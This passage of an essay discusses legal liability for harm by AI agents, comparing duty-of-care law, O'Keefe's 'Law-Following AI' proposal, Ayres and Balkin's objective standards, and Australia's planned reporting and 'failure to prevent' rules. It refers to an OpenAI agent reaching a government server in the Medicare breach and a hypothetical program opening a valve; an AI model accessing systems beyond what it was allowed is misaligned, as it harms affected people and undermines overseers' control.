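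The delay doesn't seem to have broken any rule either. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament that AI companies could decide whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australians could still blame OpenAI for the delay, since a company can wrong people without breaking the law.

Civil law offers more when somebody suffers a loss. *When Machines Malpractice* (Usback, 2025) explains how it applies to Australian health care. Hospitals and doctors owe patients a duty of care whether or not they use AI, and courts are unlikely to accept reliance on an AI recommendation as a sufficient defence. A hospital is also liable for its staff's negligence, including when an AI system influenced their decisions. Patients suing a developer will usually have to use the law on defective products.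 If an AI system acts independently, liability must still rest with the hospital or the clinicians who supervise it. The law already assigns responsibility roughly as Porter would, to the people and institutions that delegated the task.

Europe once planned special rules for such claims, but the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Medsker and Virmani report.

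#### Two proposals for agents without legal personality

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* that the law should place duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. An agent could have a duty not to break into a server without having any right to own property or vote. This is the closest legal counterpart to non-agential responsibility, since it separates having duties from being a person. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin instead treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They would hold the people behind a system to objective standards, such as reasonable care, so a court would not need to find out what the system wanted or knew.

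| | Who has the duty? | What would a court ask about the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Present offence of unauthorised access | A person or company | Did OpenAI or someone there have the required intention or knowledge? |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | The AI agent | Did the agent do what the law forbids? |
| Ayres and Balkin | The people behind the agent | Did they meet an objective standard, such as reasonable care? |

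A duty on the agent would be most useful before any harm occurs, because it would give developers a standard to build and test for. After harm occurs, the duty would achieve little alone, because the agent has no money and punishing it would be pointless. Schmitz and Bryson argue that anything taking part in a system of accountability has to respond to penalties, as people do partly because they can suffer. OpenAI might also use the duty to shield itself, by saying that the agent had broken it. Legislators could prevent this by counting an agent's breach as a breach by whoever developed or deployed the agent. List's proposal for high-stakes systems could serve a similar purpose, because it would accept an arrangement for someone to take on the liability.

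Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids both problems and doesn't depend on any theory of what an AI system is. It has a weakness in the case that worried Matthias, where everyone took reasonable care and the system still did harm. Legislators can make a company pay in such cases by adopting strict liability, which is also an objective standard, but then a court order to pay would no longer show that the company had done wrong.

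Australia seems to be moving in Ayres and Balkin's direction. In November 2026 the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents, with a regulator to enforce the rules. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that didn't take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has such a law.

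A prosecutor using this offence wouldn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach, and would probably ask why an agent without the usual safeguards could reach a government server. If the developers of the waste program and the paint company had both taken every reasonable step before the program opened the valve, neither would be guilty of the offence. The villagers could still sue for the cost of new wells wherever strict liability applied, and they could expect the company to explain what its program had done.
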